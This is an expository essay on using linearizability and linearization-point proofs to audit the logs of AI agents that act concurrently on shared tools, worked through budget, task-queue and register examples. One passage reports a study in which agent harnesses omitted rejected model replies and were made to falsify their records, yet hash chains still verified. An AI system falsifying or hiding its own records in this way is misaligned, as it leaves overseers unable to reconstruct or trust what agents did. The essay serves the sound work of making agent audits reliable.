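# Linearization points as a proof method for audit logs of AI agents acting concurrently on shared tools and state

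## What would count as a single consistent account of what several agents did?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools to do things such as read files, query databases, send messages and change settings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. The paper cites a study that identified 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

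Agents increasingly work in parallel. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding, operations and document agents running at the same time on the same code repository, computing cluster or document. Each agent has a private context, which is the running text of its instructions, tool calls and results. It can reach anything outside that text only through tool calls, and whatever two agents can both reach this way is shared state. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for such systems, argues that many of their failures are familiar concurrency problems, in which an agent acts on a value that another agent has since changed or overwrites another agent's update.

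An audit log is the record people use to work out what the agents did. Policy frameworks for agents now call for auditability, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The log therefore has to record each tool call with its parameters and output, and show any later tampering. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides auditability into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action even though the log covers it.

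An account of what several agents did has to include the order in which things happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, treats the sequence of actions, rather than the single action, as the unit of harm. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) provides a trail "ordered linearly in time" by having one supervising agent accept or decline every proposed change to the shared state and make one log entry per decision. When agents call tools directly and their calls overlap, the log does not come with such an order. Sorting the calls by start time may give a different list from sorting them by finish time, and a call that started first may well have taken effect last. The auditor therefore has to construct an order and justify it.

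Computer scientists first met this problem in programs whose processes share memory. In 1990 Herlihy and Wing, in *Linearizability*, proposed a test for one-at-a-time accounts of overlapping operations. An account is acceptable if each operation could have had its whole effect at a single instant, called its linearization point, between its start and its end. No published work seems to apply the whole method to the audit logs of AI agents, so the shared-budget example and its implications for auditors are extrapolated from the established definitions.

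### Histories and linearizations

An operation is one call on a shared resource. It runs from its invocation, when the request goes out, to its response, when the reply comes back. A history is the time-ordered record of all agents' invocations and responses. One operation precedes another if its response comes before the other's invocation, and two operations overlap if neither precedes the other. An operation is pending if it has an invocation but no recorded response.

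Herlihy and Wing assume that each process (here, each agent) has at most one operation in progress at a time. An agent breaks this assumption whenever its model issues several tool calls in one reply. Their 1990 paper already provides a solution by treating a child process as a separate process that does nothing before it splits off or after it rejoins. A batch of three parallel calls then counts as three processes.

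Whether a reply is correct depends on the sequential specification, which defines the correct responses when operations run one at a time. Ordinary tool documentation is often close to this already, since it describes each operation separately by the state before the call, the state after it and the reply. The textbook chapter *Concurrent Objects* points out that such a description grows only with the number of operations and can ignore the object's intermediate states during a call.

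A history *H* is linearizable if it passes the following test. Decide for each pending operation whether it took effect; give those that did a suitable response and drop the others. Then look for a one-at-a-time order *S* of the remaining operations such that

- each agent makes the same calls and gets the same replies, in the same sequence, as in *H*;
- every reply is correct under the sequential specification;
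- if one operation precedes another in *H*, it also comes first in *S*.

Any *S* that meets these conditions is a linearization of *H*. The last condition can be written <_H ⊆ <_S, where <_H is precedence in *H* and <_S is the order in *S*. Overlapping operations may appear in either order, as long as the replies are correct for that order.

Listing the operations in an order that keeps every precedence is equivalent to choosing an instant for each operation inside its interval. Sorting the operations by their instants gives such an order. In the other direction, we can go through a linearization from the front and place each operation's instant just after the latest invocation so far, including its own. That instant could fall after the operation's response only if an operation earlier in the list had started after this one finished. This cannot happen, because the linearization would then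 have listed this operation before the other.

Requiring that suitable linearization points exist therefore adds no further condition on a finished history. Proofs about programs are harder because they require finding a step in the code that serves as the linearization point in every possible run.

### Three agents and a budget of 100

Suppose three agents share a budget that starts at 100, using a tool with two operations. `reserve(n)` subtracts *n* and replies "ok" if at least *n* remains; otherwise it changes nothing and replies "refused". `read` replies with the amount left. That is the whole sequential specification. The log records three calls, with all times on one clock.

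| Agent | Operation | Invocation | Response | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `reserve(60)` | 0 | 6 | ok |
| B | `reserve(60)` | 2 | 8 | refused |
| C | `read` | 7 | 9 | 40 |

A precedes C, because A's response at 6 comes before C's invocation at 7. B overlaps both. Of the six possible orders, real time rules out the three that put C before A, which leaves A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C.

Exactly two of these orders match the replies in the log. In A, B, C, the budget falls to 40, B is refused because it asks for more than remains, and C reads 40. In A, C, B, the budget falls to 40, C reads 40, and B is then refused. The order B, A, C doesn't match, because B would find the full 100 and get "ok", but the log has a refusal. Points at 3, 5 and 8 for A, B and C give the order A, B, C, and moving C's point to 7.4 and B's to 7.8 gives A, C, B.

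Every step of the elimination used the replies. If this log lacked them, all three orders would pass, so the thin log that Nian and colleagues describe would be of little use.

Other agents' responses can also show whether a pending operation took effect. Suppose A's connection drops and the log never receives its response, but B's refusal and C's reading of 40 are unchanged. Without A's reservation, the budget would still hold 100, which is inconsistent with both replies. The auditor must therefore complete A's operation with an "ok", which allows the same two orders as before. If the log held only A's invocation, it would be consistent with the reservation either taking effect or not.

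If C had read 100 in the original log and nothing else had changed, no order would fit and the history would not be linearizable. A had its "ok" by time 6 and no operation puts money back, so at most 40 remained from then on. A, B, C and A, C, B both require C to read 40, and B, A, C is still ruled out by B's refusal. An ordinary cause would be that C read a stale copy from a cache that A's reservation had not yet reached.

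This log would pass under a weaker condition, sequential consistency, which Herlihy and Wing credit to Leslie Lamport. Sequential consistency also requires a one-at-a-time order with correct replies, but it preserves only the order of operations within each agent and ignores real time between agents. Each agent here performs a single operation, so all six orders are allowed again. The order C, A, B makes every reply correct, since C reads 100, A takes 60, and B is refused.

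That order would be false as an audit finding because it puts C's read before a reservation that had finished before C began. Even if A had messaged C at 6.5 to report the reservation, so that C knew of it before reading, the account would still place the read first. *Concurrent Objects* illustrates the same problem with a bank that bounces Friday's rent check because it has moved Monday's paycheck deposit after the check.

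Sequential consistency has a further defect for anyone who audits more than one tool, because each tool's log can be sequentially consistent on its own even when the combined log is not. Herlihy and Wing show this with two first-in, first-out queues, *p* and *q*. Agent A adds *x* to *p* and then *x* to *q*. Agent B adds *y* to *q* and then *y* to *p*. Then A takes *y* from *p*, and B takes *x* from *q*. Each queue has an acceptable order on its own. For *y* to leave *p* first, B must have added to *p* before A did, and for *x* to leave *q* first, A must have added to *q* before B did. But A added to *p* before *q*, and B added to *q* before *p*, so the four requirements form a cycle and no single order satisfies them all.

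Linearizability does not have this defect. Herlihy and Wing prove that a history is linearizable exactly when the part of it involving each object is linearizable. An auditor can therefore check the budget, the repository and the calendar separately, and if all three pass, some overall order fits all the results. The theorem applies to single operations and does not extend to serializability, the condition that whole tasks of many operations could have run one after another.

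### Fitting the log and being what happened

A linearizability check shows whether at least one order of events fits the log. It doesn't show whether that order is the only one that fits, or whether the effects happened in that order. These three questions are easy to confuse because a numbered list of events seems to answer them all.

The definition does not require that only one order fit the record, and often several do. Dongol and Derrick (2014), in *Verifying linearizability*, give an example with a stack, where the last item in is the first out. Two processes push *a* and *b* onto an empty stack in overlapping operations, and either order fits. A later pop returns *b*, so *b* must have been pushed last, and only one order remains. If two further pops then both return *a*, no order fits. Later operations can settle an earlier ambiguity or expose a fault, but only if a process happens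 to perform them.

Nothing like that follows in the budget log, so the auditor is left with two possible orders: A, B, C and A, C, B. In both, A's reservation takes effect before B's refusal and C's read, and the budget ends at 40. The auditor can therefore determine whether B was refused because of A, provided the tool follows its specification, but not whether the tool had already refused B when C read the budget. The defensible account is what all the linearizations share. Reporting A, B, C as the sequence of events would add a claim for which the log contains no evidence.

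Even when only one order fits the log, it may not be the order in which the operations took effect. Dongol and Derrick note that a history contains only invocations and responses, so an operation's internal steps, including its linearization point, can't be observed in it. If C's read ran from 9 to 10 instead, A, B, C would be the only order that fits. But the tool may have refused B at time 2.5 because of a rate limit, without checking the budget, and recorded A's reservation at time 3. The tool would then have decided B's call before A's. The inference would be wrong because it assumed a specification in which "refused" always means the budget was insufficient, while the real tool also used it for rate limits.

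The log may also be wrong. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them the record is written only by the harness, the code that calls tools on the model's behalf. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some model replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, and each of those records looked complete and orderly. The study also made another harness falsify its record as it ran, dropping a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 more. A hash chain, which ties each entry to the one before it, verified on all 28 falsified records. It reveals later edits, but not whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it.

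A linearizability check catches some omissions. If A's operation is missing from the original budget log, no order fits, because nothing explains B's refusal or C's reading of 40. If B's operation is missing instead, the order A, C fits, and nothing shows that B asked for money and was refused. The check can detect a missing operation only if a remaining reply depends on it, so a log can pass without its refused requests and reads, which change nothing.

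## How does a linearization-point proof work?

An auditor who checks a log starts from the replies and looks for an order of operations that could have produced them. Someone who has the tool's code can instead prove that every history the tool could produce has such an order, usually by finding the linearization points in the code. New algorithms still come with proofs of this kind. For example, *Making History-Independence-Preserving LL/SC Swappable* (2026) places the linearization points of some of its operations at successful updates of shared memory.

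The recipe has three parts:

1. Name the step of the code at which each operation takes effect. The step can differ with the reply, but each execution of an operation must pass exactly one, as Vafeiadis explains in *Automatically Proving Linearizability*.
2. Show that this step falls between the operation's invocation and its response.
3. Show, by induction over the steps of an arbitrary run, that the tool's state and replies match the sequential specification.

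*Mechanized Metatheory of Forward Reasoning for End-to-End Linearizability Proofs* (Kent, Yavuz and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to do the third part, called forward simulation. The prover keeps an imaginary reference copy of the tool that performs each operation in a single step. Whenever the real tool reaches an operation's point, the prover runs that operation on the reference copy and notes the reply. At any moment, each agent is idle, has called an operation but not yet reached its point, or has passed the point and has a noted reply. If the real tool always returns the noted reply, the reference copy has run the same operations one at a time with the same results, so the order of the points is a linearization.

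The second part of the recipe preserves real-time order, as Khyzha (2018) notes in *Proving consistency of concurrent data structures and transactional memory systems*. Pending operations need no special treatment. The prover treats those that have passed their linearization points as having taken effect and drops the rest.

The simple form of this proof works only if the prover can recognise each linearization point when the execution reaches it, which isn't possible for every linearizable algorithm.

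### A budget tool with known code

The code below could implement the budget tool that agents A, B and C shared. This invented example follows the pattern of Treiber's stack, which Dongol and Derrick use to introduce the method.

```
reserve(n):
1   v := balance
2   if v < n: return "refused"
3   if CAS(balance, v, v - n): return "ok"
4   go to line 1

read():
5   r := balance
6   return r
```

`CAS` stands for compare-and-set, an instruction that most processors provide. In one indivisible step, it compares `balance` with `v` and, if they are equal, replaces `balance` with `v - n` and returns true. Otherwise it changes nothing and returns false. A reservation reads the balance, fails if there is too little, and otherwise tries to subtract the amount. If another agent has changed the balance in the meantime, the reservation starts again.

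A successful reservation takes effect at its successful compare-and-set, and a `read` takes effect at line 5. A refusal takes effect at the last execution of line 1, when the tool reads a balance that is too low. The proof doesn't use line 2, where the code decides to refuse, because that line examines only the private copy `v`. Suppose the tool also had a `refund` operation, and another agent refunded 60 between the two lines. The budget would cover the request by line 2, so a refusal at that instant would contradict the specification. Dongol and Derrick make the same point about Treiber's stack, where an attempt to take an item from an empty stack takes effect when the code reads the shared pointer, not when it later tests its copy.

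All these steps belong to the operation's own code, so they run after its invocation and before its response. That leaves the induction. The claim is that after every step the real balance equals the reference copy's balance, and every operation past its point will return the reply noted for it. Both balances start at 100. A call, a response and the private test at line 2 leave both balances alone. The remaining steps are as follows:

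- Line 1 reads `v ≥ n`. Nothing shared changes, and the operation has not yet taken effect.
- Line 1 reads `v < n`. This is the operation's point. The reference copy also holds `v`, so it replies "refused" and keeps its balance. The real code can now only go to line 2 and return "refused".
- The compare-and-set at line 3 succeeds. This is the operation's point. The balance was `v` at that instant, and line 2 lets the code continue only if `v ≥ n`. The reference copy therefore replies "ok" and falls to `v - n`, as the real balance does.
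- The compare-and-set at line 3 fails. Nothing shared changes, and the operation returns to line 1 without having taken effect.
- Line 5 reads the balance. The reference copy replies with the same number.

No operation can pass two linearization points, because once it reads a value that is too low or its compare-and-set succeeds, it can only return. This completes the proof.

The compare-and-set succeeds even if the balance has changed and then changed back since line 1. This is harmless here because the specification depends only on the amount available when the operation takes effect. In pointer-based structures, the same sequence of changes can corrupt the data. Dongol and Derrick call this the ABA problem and avoid it in Treiber's stack by assuming automatic memory management.

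The following run produces exactly the log in which A got "ok", B was refused and C read 40.

| Time | Step | Balance afterwards | Operation taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A calls `reserve(60)` | 100 | |
| 1 | A reads 100 | 100 | |
| 2 | B calls `reserve(60)` | 100 | |
| 3 | B reads 100 | 100 | |
| 4 | A's compare-and-set from 100 to 40 succeeds | 40 | A: ok |
| 5 | B's compare-and-set from 100 to 40 fails | 40 | |
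| 6 | A receives "ok" | 40 | |
| 7 | C calls `read` | 40 | |
| 7.4 | C reads 40 | 40 | C: 40 |
| 7.8 | B reads 40 | 40 | B: refused |
| 8 | B receives "refused" | 40 | |
| 9 | C receives 40 | 40 | |

B's linearization point cannot be its first reading, at time 3, because the reference copy held 100 then and would have granted the request. B takes effect only on its second attempt, after C. The log alone allows two orders, A, B, C and A, C, B, but the internal steps show that the order in this run was A, C, B. If B's second reading had happened at 7.2 instead, the log would be identical but the order would be A, B, C.

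### What a proof covers and a log check doesn't

The induction does not depend on how many agents there are, when they call, or how much they ask for. Verification researchers express this with a "most general client", an imaginary program that may call any operation with any argument at any time. A proof that holds for this program holds for every real program that uses only the tool's operations. This matters for AI agents because nobody can say in advance what they will do.

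A log check covers only the run in the log, so it may miss a mistake that rarely causes a failure. In *Mizzle*, Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026) put a one-line mistake into a version of Treiber's stack, so that the compare-and-set compares the stack with a fresh reading of itself instead of with the earlier copy. On an eight-core machine, a test program written to expose the mistake often needed more than a thousand runs to fail.

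The same mistake in the budget tool would turn line 3 into `CAS(balance, balance, v - n)`. If A and B each try to reserve 60, both may read a balance of 100 before A reduces it to 40. B's compare-and-set then compares 40 with itself, succeeds, and sets the balance to 40. Both agents get "ok" and have together reserved 120 out of 100, whereas the reference copy, with a balance of 40, would reject B's request. The induction reveals the fault without running the code, because success at line 3 no longer shows that the balance was `v`.

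Agents may make such a fault harder to notice. According to *Position*, a database transaction takes microseconds, while a step of model inference takes seconds to minutes. One agent's call will therefore probably seldom fall between the read and the update in another agent's call, and a year of clean logs would be weak evidence that the tool is correct. Programs that examine every short run of a few threads do better, and Vafeiadis says they find bugs quickly, but they don't examine longer runs.

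A single bad history is enough to show that a tool is not linearizable. Moine and colleagues built a logic in which a language model must back each bug report with a machine-checked proof that the bad history can occur. A model using this logic certified planted bugs for less than a dollar each on average, and found two previously unknown linearizability bugs in Saturn, a library of concurrent data structures.

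For an auditor, the proof and the log check complement each other. The proof guarantees that every run has some correct order, but it doesn't identify that order for a particular run. To identify it, the auditor would need a record of the linearization points, and a tool that writes its log entry after the effect can record them in the wrong order. The proof also helps the auditor interpret a failed check, because if the log of a proved tool fits no correct order, either the log is wrong or one of the proof's assumptions was false.

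### Several tools on one time line

Agents usually work with several tools at once. Herlihy and Wing showed that a history is linearizable exactly when each object's part of it is linearizable, and linearization points give a short proof. Suppose each tool's history is linearizable. Then every completed operation has a point inside its interval, chosen so that each tool's replies are correct in the order of that tool's points. Pending operations that took effect have points after their invocations. We sort the points of all the tools by time, breaking ties between different tools either way. The resulting list *S* is a linearization of the whole history, for three reasons.

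First, the replies are correct. Removing every other tool's operations from *S* leaves one tool's operations in the order of their own points, and a tool's replies depend only on its own operations. Second, *S* keeps every precedence, even between operations on different tools. If *e* precedes *f*, then

point(*e*) ≤ response(*e*) < invocation(*f*) ≤ point(*f*),

so *e* comes first. Third, each agent's calls stay in sequence, because an agent's earlier call precedes its later one. The converse is immediate, since taking one tool's operations out of an overall linearization gives a linearization for that tool.

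The argument does not require the tools' code, because any linearization of a finished history supplies suitable points. It therefore also applies to tools that the auditor has checked only through their logs. Herlihy and Wing's original proof does not use points. They combine the tools' separate orders with the real-time order and show that the result cannot contain a cycle. Linearization points rule out cycles because they all lie on a single line. Lin (2014) gives another proof, which constructs the combined order using a method inspired by multiway merging, the standard technique for combining several sorted lists into one.

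The argument requires each operation to belong to a single tool. A `transfer` that moves money between two separately kept budgets belongs to neither budget, so the auditor would have to treat the two as one object with one specification.

The proof also requires a common time line for all agents and tools. Suppose agent 1 writes a file to a repository and, after the call returns, posts "done" on a message board. Agent 2 reads "done", then looks in the repository and finds it empty. On the common time line, the write ended before the post began. The post must have begun before agent 2 finished reading it, and agent 2 looked in the repository only after that. The write therefore precedes the look-up, and since nobody removed the file, the repository's history fails its own check.

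*Making Linearizability Compositional for Partially Ordered Executions* (Doherty, Dongol and colleagues, 2018) uses two stacks to show how this fails when processes share no single view of time. In the case of the two agents, the only known order is the one within each agent, so the write and the look-up count as overlapping, as do the post and the reading of it. The repository passes its check if the look-up comes first, and the board passes if the post comes first. But no combined order fits both results and keeps each agent's calls in sequence. The paper repairs the theorem by also recording which operations' effects were visible to which others. Since agent 2 saw the post, we can infer that the write came before the look-up, so the repository fails its check again.

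The theorem still applies to tools on separate servers, because they share one physical time even if their clocks disagree, provided each tool's own record correctly shows which of its calls preceded which. But disagreeing clocks can cause errors when an auditor sorts calls by recorded time. If the repository's clock runs two seconds fast, the write may carry a later time than the post that announced it, and the auditor will then put the two in the wrong order.

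Sequential consistency doesn't combine in this way because its orders need not come from instants inside the operations' intervals. In Herlihy and Wing's example with the queues *p* and *q*, A finished adding to *p* before B began, yet the only acceptable order for *p* puts B's addition first, which no choice of instants inside the two intervals can produce. The same is true of *q* with the agents exchanged, so the two queues' orders can't be merged by sorting such instants.

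### What the proof takes for granted

The proof of the budget tool used the tool's code, a sequential specification, atomic base steps, and an assurance that nothing bypasses the tool. Someone running AI agents may not have these.

A linearization-point proof requires the tool's code, which supplies the steps to name and the cases for the induction. The labour of writing proofs was also a serious obstacle, but it is now much smaller. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave a general coding agent the four core modules of Iris, a framework for proving concurrent programs correct. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas without expert help, as well as 217 about Rust's standard libraries. Iris also has the necessary rules. Zhang, Gregersen and Tassarotti (2026), in *Completeness of Logical Atomicity for Linearizability in Concurrent Separation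 Logic*, proved that every linearizable data structure has a derivable Iris specification that treats its operations as atomic. But the coding agent worked from source files that already contained the definitions and the statements to prove. An operator whose vendor shows only requests and replies has no such files, and a proof for one version of a tool doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

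The specification must define which replies are correct in each state, though it may allow more than one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a bag, from which an operation may remove any item. A similar specification could cover a search tool that returns any ten matching documents. However, an auditor can infer less from a reply when the specification is looser. Allowing "refused" at any time would make the specification fit a budget tool with rate limits, but B's refusal would then no longer be evidence that the money had run out.

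The base steps, here the reads and the compare-and-set, must be indivisible. Inside one computer, the processor ensures this. A tool that keeps its balance in a web service needs an equivalent, and Khan (2026) points out in *S-Bus* that HTTP has had one since 1999. The server labels each version of a resource with a tag. A client can send the tag back with its update, and the server rejects the update if the version has changed. The budget tool could use this for line 3, but only if the server compares the tag and writes the new value in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two updates could both pass the comparison before either is written.

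Reads need the same care. A stale cached balance at line 1 can cause a wrong refusal if someone has refunded money since it was cached, but it can't cause a wrong "ok", because the conditional update would fail. Line 5 would return the stale number.

Finally, every access has to go through the tool. Herlihy and Wing build this into their definition of an object, whose operations are "the only means to create and manipulate that object". Khyzha uses the term "interference freedom" for the corresponding assumption about client programs. The induction covered every line of the tool's code, but not an administrator editing the balance directly in the database. After such an edit, the real balance and the reference copy differ, and the proof no longer guarantees any later reply.

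Agents with a command line can make such edits in their ordinary work. Lyu and colleagues tested their system on a target where agents had only a bash shell and no list of tools. A shell command can read or change almost anything, so there was no small set of operations to specify. Their software built a library of 25 tools for that target as the agents worked. Such a library gives a prover definite operations to specify, but the proofs would hold only if agents could no longer reach the same state through the shell.

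## What if an operation's instant depends on later events?

In the budget tool, each operation took effect at a step of its own code, and the prover could recognise that step as soon as the tool ran it. In some well-known algorithms, an operation takes effect at a step in another operation's code, which requires only a small change to the proof. In others, nobody can identify the step until later. This causes a problem for the log as well as the proof, because an operation can finish before anyone can say where it belongs in the order.

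### Taking effect through another call

In some algorithms, one operation completes the work of another. *Proving Linearizability Using Partial Orders (Extended Version)* (Khyzha, Dodds and colleagues, 2017) calls this pattern helping. Suppose a version of the budget tool has each call post its request on a shared list, and whichever call holds the lock on the budget carries out all posted requests and writes a reply next to each. If A's call posts `reserve(60)` while B's call holds the lock, A's reservation takes effect at a step of B's call.

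That step still lies between A's invocation and A's response, because B's call can't carry out a request before A posts it, and A's call returns only once it finds a reply. So the prover runs A's reservation on the reference copy when B's call reaches that step, and the rest of the induction is unchanged.

A trace of the tool's writes would show B's call lowering the budget by 60, even though A asked for the money. For an auditor to assign responsibility correctly, the log must record both which call made each write and whose request that write carried out.

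### A task queue without fixed linearization points

Herlihy and Wing's 1990 paper also contains a first-in, first-out queue that is notoriously hard to prove correct. Here, agents use it as a task queue, adding tasks and taking them.

```
back := 0
slots[0], slots[1], ... := empty

add(task):
1   i := FETCH_INC(back)
2   slots[i] := task
3   return "ok"

take():
4   n := back
5   for i := 0 to n - 1:
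6       t := SWAP(slots[i], empty)
7       if t is not empty: return t
8   go to line 4
```

`FETCH_INC` returns the current value of `back` and increments it in one indivisible step. `SWAP` empties a slot and returns what was in it, also in one step. An `add` reserves the next slot and then fills it. A `take` searches the reserved slots from the front, returns the first task it finds, and starts again if it finds none. The sequential specification requires `take` to return the oldest task. It defines no reply for an empty queue, so a `take` on an empty queue keeps searching.

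Searching from the front keeps tasks in order when their additions don't overlap. Suppose the addition of *x* finished before the addition of *y* began, and a `take` returns *y*. The `take` must have read `back` after *y* had its slot, and by then *x* had already gone into a lower slot. The `take` checked that slot before reaching *y* and found it empty, so another `take` must have already removed *x*.

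A full proof is much longer. The queue has seven lines of code, but Herlihy and Wing needed an eighteen-line invariant (a statement that stays true throughout every run) and a 14-page technical report, according to *A Universal Technique for Machine-Certified Proofs of Linearizable Algorithms* (Jayanti, Jayanti and colleagues, 2023).

The difficulty comes from additions that overlap. Consider a run that starts like this:

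1. A calls `add(a)`, reserves slot 0 and stalls before filling it.
2. B calls `add(b)`, reserves slot 1, fills it and gets the reply "ok".

Agent C now calls `take`. What it gets depends on whether A fills slot 0 before C looks there.

| | A fills slot 0 before C looks | C looks before A fills slot 0 |
|---|---|---|
| What C finds | `a` in slot 0 | nothing in slot 0, then `b` in slot 1 |
| C's reply | `a` | `b` |
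| Orders that fit once all three have finished | A, B, C | B, A, C and B, C, A |

Both outcomes are linearizable, but no line of `add` is the linearization point in both. If the point is line 1, A's addition always comes before B's, which is wrong when C gets `b`. If the point is line 2, B's addition comes first whenever B fills its slot first, which is wrong when C gets `a`. When C gets `a` after B fills its slot first, A's instant must come before B's reply, when A had not yet put its task in the queue. Nobody watching the run at that moment could have known this, because C might still have got `b`.

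### Strong linearizability

Anyone who wants to fix the order while the agents are still running needs more than linearizability. Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011), in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*, defined the stronger property and called it strong linearizability. A tool has it if there is a function *f* that assigns a linearization to every run, finished or not, such that

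if run *G* is a beginning of run *H*, then *f*(*G*) is a beginning of *f*(*H*).

The runs here include the tool's internal steps. As a run continues, *f* may add operations only at the end of the order and may not remove or rearrange any.

The budget tool is strongly linearizable, because each operation's point depends only on steps that have already happened. The task queue is not. Let *G* be the run up to B's reply. Then *f*(*G*) must contain B's addition, which has finished, and it may or may not contain A's. There are three possibilities:

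- If *f*(*G*) is A, B, then `a` is at the front of the queue in every continuation, and C can't get `b`.
- If *f*(*G*) is B alone or B, A, then `b` is at the front, and C can't get `a`.

Since C can still get either task, no choice of *f* works. This run is constructed, but Kent and colleagues also cite the queue as an algorithm whose linearization points depend on later events.

An auditor can detect the defect only by comparing the logs of two runs that start in the same way and then need different orders. Golab and colleagues point out that linearizability is a condition on each history separately, while strong linearizability is a condition on all of a tool's histories together. For any single linearizable run, we can construct afterwards an account that only ever grew. To do this, we take a linearization of the whole run and, for each moment, keep its shortest prefix that contains every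 operation finished by then.

### Committing to an order in an append-only log

An append-only log can record each invocation and response as it happens, whatever the tool. But if the log also gives each operation a permanent place in the order, it has to put B's addition before or after A's when B gets its reply, and C's next call may contradict that choice. If the log puts B's addition first and C then gets `a`, an auditor replaying the log will conclude that the queue handed out a newer task before an older one, when in fact the queue worked correctly and the log has the order wrong.

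The log can avoid this by leaving the order of A and B open and adding an entry once later events settle it. Waiting until both calls have returned isn't always enough. Khyzha and colleagues study a time-stamped queue in which each task's stamp is an interval, and one stamp is earlier than another only if its interval ends before the other begins. Two overlapping additions can both return with unordered stamps. A later `take` then removes either task, depending on where it starts its search. If nobody takes the tasks, the order stays open, and the correct audit finding is that the two additions overlapped.

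Alternatively, the operator can change the tool. A lock around `add` would stop B from reserving a slot until A had filled its own. Each addition would then take effect at line 2, and each take would do so at its successful swap, so a recorder that could see those steps could place each operation immediately. But if A stalled while holding the lock, no other agent could add a task.

Compare-and-set, the instruction in the budget tool, is an alternative to locks. Golab and colleagues note that a system with this instruction can implement any object in a strongly linearizable way. *Strong Linearizability using Primitives with Consensus Number 2* (Attiya, Castañeda and Enea, 2024) considers three weaker instructions, fetch-and-add, swap and test-and-set (which sets a bit and returns its old value). It proves that with only these, three or more processes can't have a queue that is both strongly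 linearizable and lock-free, meaning that some operation always completes as long as processes keep taking steps.

Their proof shows that such a queue would let three processes agree on a winner. Each process adds its own name. Once any one addition has finished, strong linearizability fixes the name at the front. Each process then reads a consistent copy of the memory and works out privately which name a `take` would return. They all get the same name, which contradicts an earlier theorem that three processes can't reach agreement with these instructions alone. Herlihy and Wing's queue isn't lock-free, because takes on an empty queue can search forever without any of them finishing. The result therefore doesn't cover it, which is why it needed the separate argument about A, B and C.

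### Proofs that keep several orders open

The task queue is linearizable, so a proof method that can't handle it is too narrow. Khyzha and colleagues replace the single growing list with a partial order, in which some pairs of operations have no order yet. The prover can change it in three ways:

- When an operation starts, it enters the partial order after every operation that has already finished.
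- At any time, the prover can put one operation before another, as long as this creates no cycle.
- By the time an operation returns, the prover must have recorded its reply.

At every point in the run, every one-at-a-time order of the finished operations that agrees with the partial order must satisfy the specification. In the run with A, B and C, the prover leaves the two additions unordered until C removes a task, then places that task's addition first. An audit log could likewise include entries that record orderings as they become known.

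Kent and colleagues describe this method as incomplete, meaning that some tools are linearizable but can't be proved so this way. A partial order can leave the order of two operations open, but it can't express some other constraints, such as a requirement that A come either before both B and C or after both.

Jayanti and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking all possible linearizations. The prover keeps a set of reference copies of the tool, rather than just one, to cover every way of linearizing the run so far. Each copy holds the tool's state and records which pending operations have taken effect on it, and with what replies. When an agent calls an operation, the prover enters the call on every copy. After each step, any pending operations may take effect in any order, so one copy can give rise to several. When an operation returns, the prover discards every copy on which it has not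 taken effect or has a different reply. Jayanti and colleagues prove that the tool is linearizable if and only if this set never becomes empty in any run.

For the task queue, the set develops as follows if A fills its slot before C looks there.

| Moment | Orders still possible |
|---|---|
| B has its reply and A is stalled | B alone; A, B; B, A |
| A has filled its slot and returned | A, B; B, A |
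| C has received `a` | A, B, C |

If C instead gets `b` while A is stalled, the order (A, B) is no longer possible, and the possible orders are (B, C), (B, A, C) and (B, C, A). When A returns, (B, C) is no longer possible either, because it omits A's addition.

The prover can discard copies as long as at least one always remains. In their proof of the queue, Jayanti and colleagues let additions take effect only when some call reserves a slot, so a stalled addition can take effect at a step of another agent's call. They also prove that a tool is strongly linearizable if and only if the prover can keep exactly one copy at every moment. This is possible for the budget tool but not for the queue, because C's next result may rule out whichever order the prover keeps after B's reply.

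Jayanti and colleagues call their method sound and complete, meaning that it never proves a non-linearizable tool linearizable, and that every linearizable tool has a proof of this kind. Finding that proof can still be hard. The prover has to discover an invariant strong enough to show that the set never becomes empty, which requires understanding why the algorithm works. Once Jayanti and colleagues had such an invariant for the queue, a proof checker verified the argument.

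Only the theorem connecting the never-empty set to linearizability had not been machine-checked. In 2025, Kent and colleagues proved both soundness and completeness in the proof assistant Rocq. They then used the theorem to give a fully machine-checked proof of a small register whose linearization points depend on later events.

They also listed as an open question whether Iris has an atomic specification for every linearizable data structure. Zhang and colleagues later proved that it does. As with the append-only log, points chosen for the beginning of a run might not fit what follows. They solved this with prophecy variables, imaginary variables that supply the arguments and replies of later calls in advance, so they could choose points that fit the whole run. A live log has no such information, so the result helps people who verify tools more than people who record them. Verifiers can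 also use the result to carry over proofs made by other methods. Zhang and colleagues used Jayanti's method, among others, to obtain Iris specifications for queues with future-dependent points.

### When agents make random choices

Golab and colleagues introduced strong linearizability because of programs that make random choices. Language-model agents often make such choices, since their models usually sample their outputs. Replacing an instantaneous tool with a linearizable one adds no outcomes, but it can change how often each outcome occurs.

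One of their examples is a register, which holds a single value, initially 1. A writer stores 2, flips a fair coin, and then stores 0 or 2 depending on the result. A reader reads the register once. A scheduler decides who takes the next step and tries to make the average reading as low as possible. If reads and writes are instantaneous, it can't get the average below 1, even if it can see the result of the flip. Reading at the start gives 1, reading between the writes gives 2, and reading at the end gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, which averages 1.

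Now suppose the register is a row of bits numbered from 0, and the position of the lowest bit set to 1 is the value. To write *v*, the code sets bit *v* and then clears all the lower bits. To read, it searches upwards for a set bit, checks the lower bits again on the way back down, and returns the position of the lowest one it found set. The scheduler lets the reader search upwards until it finds bit 1 set, then runs the writer to completion, then lets the reader check bit 0. If the writer's last value was 0, the reader returns 0. If it was 2, bit 0 is clear and the reader returns 1. The average reading is now 1/2.

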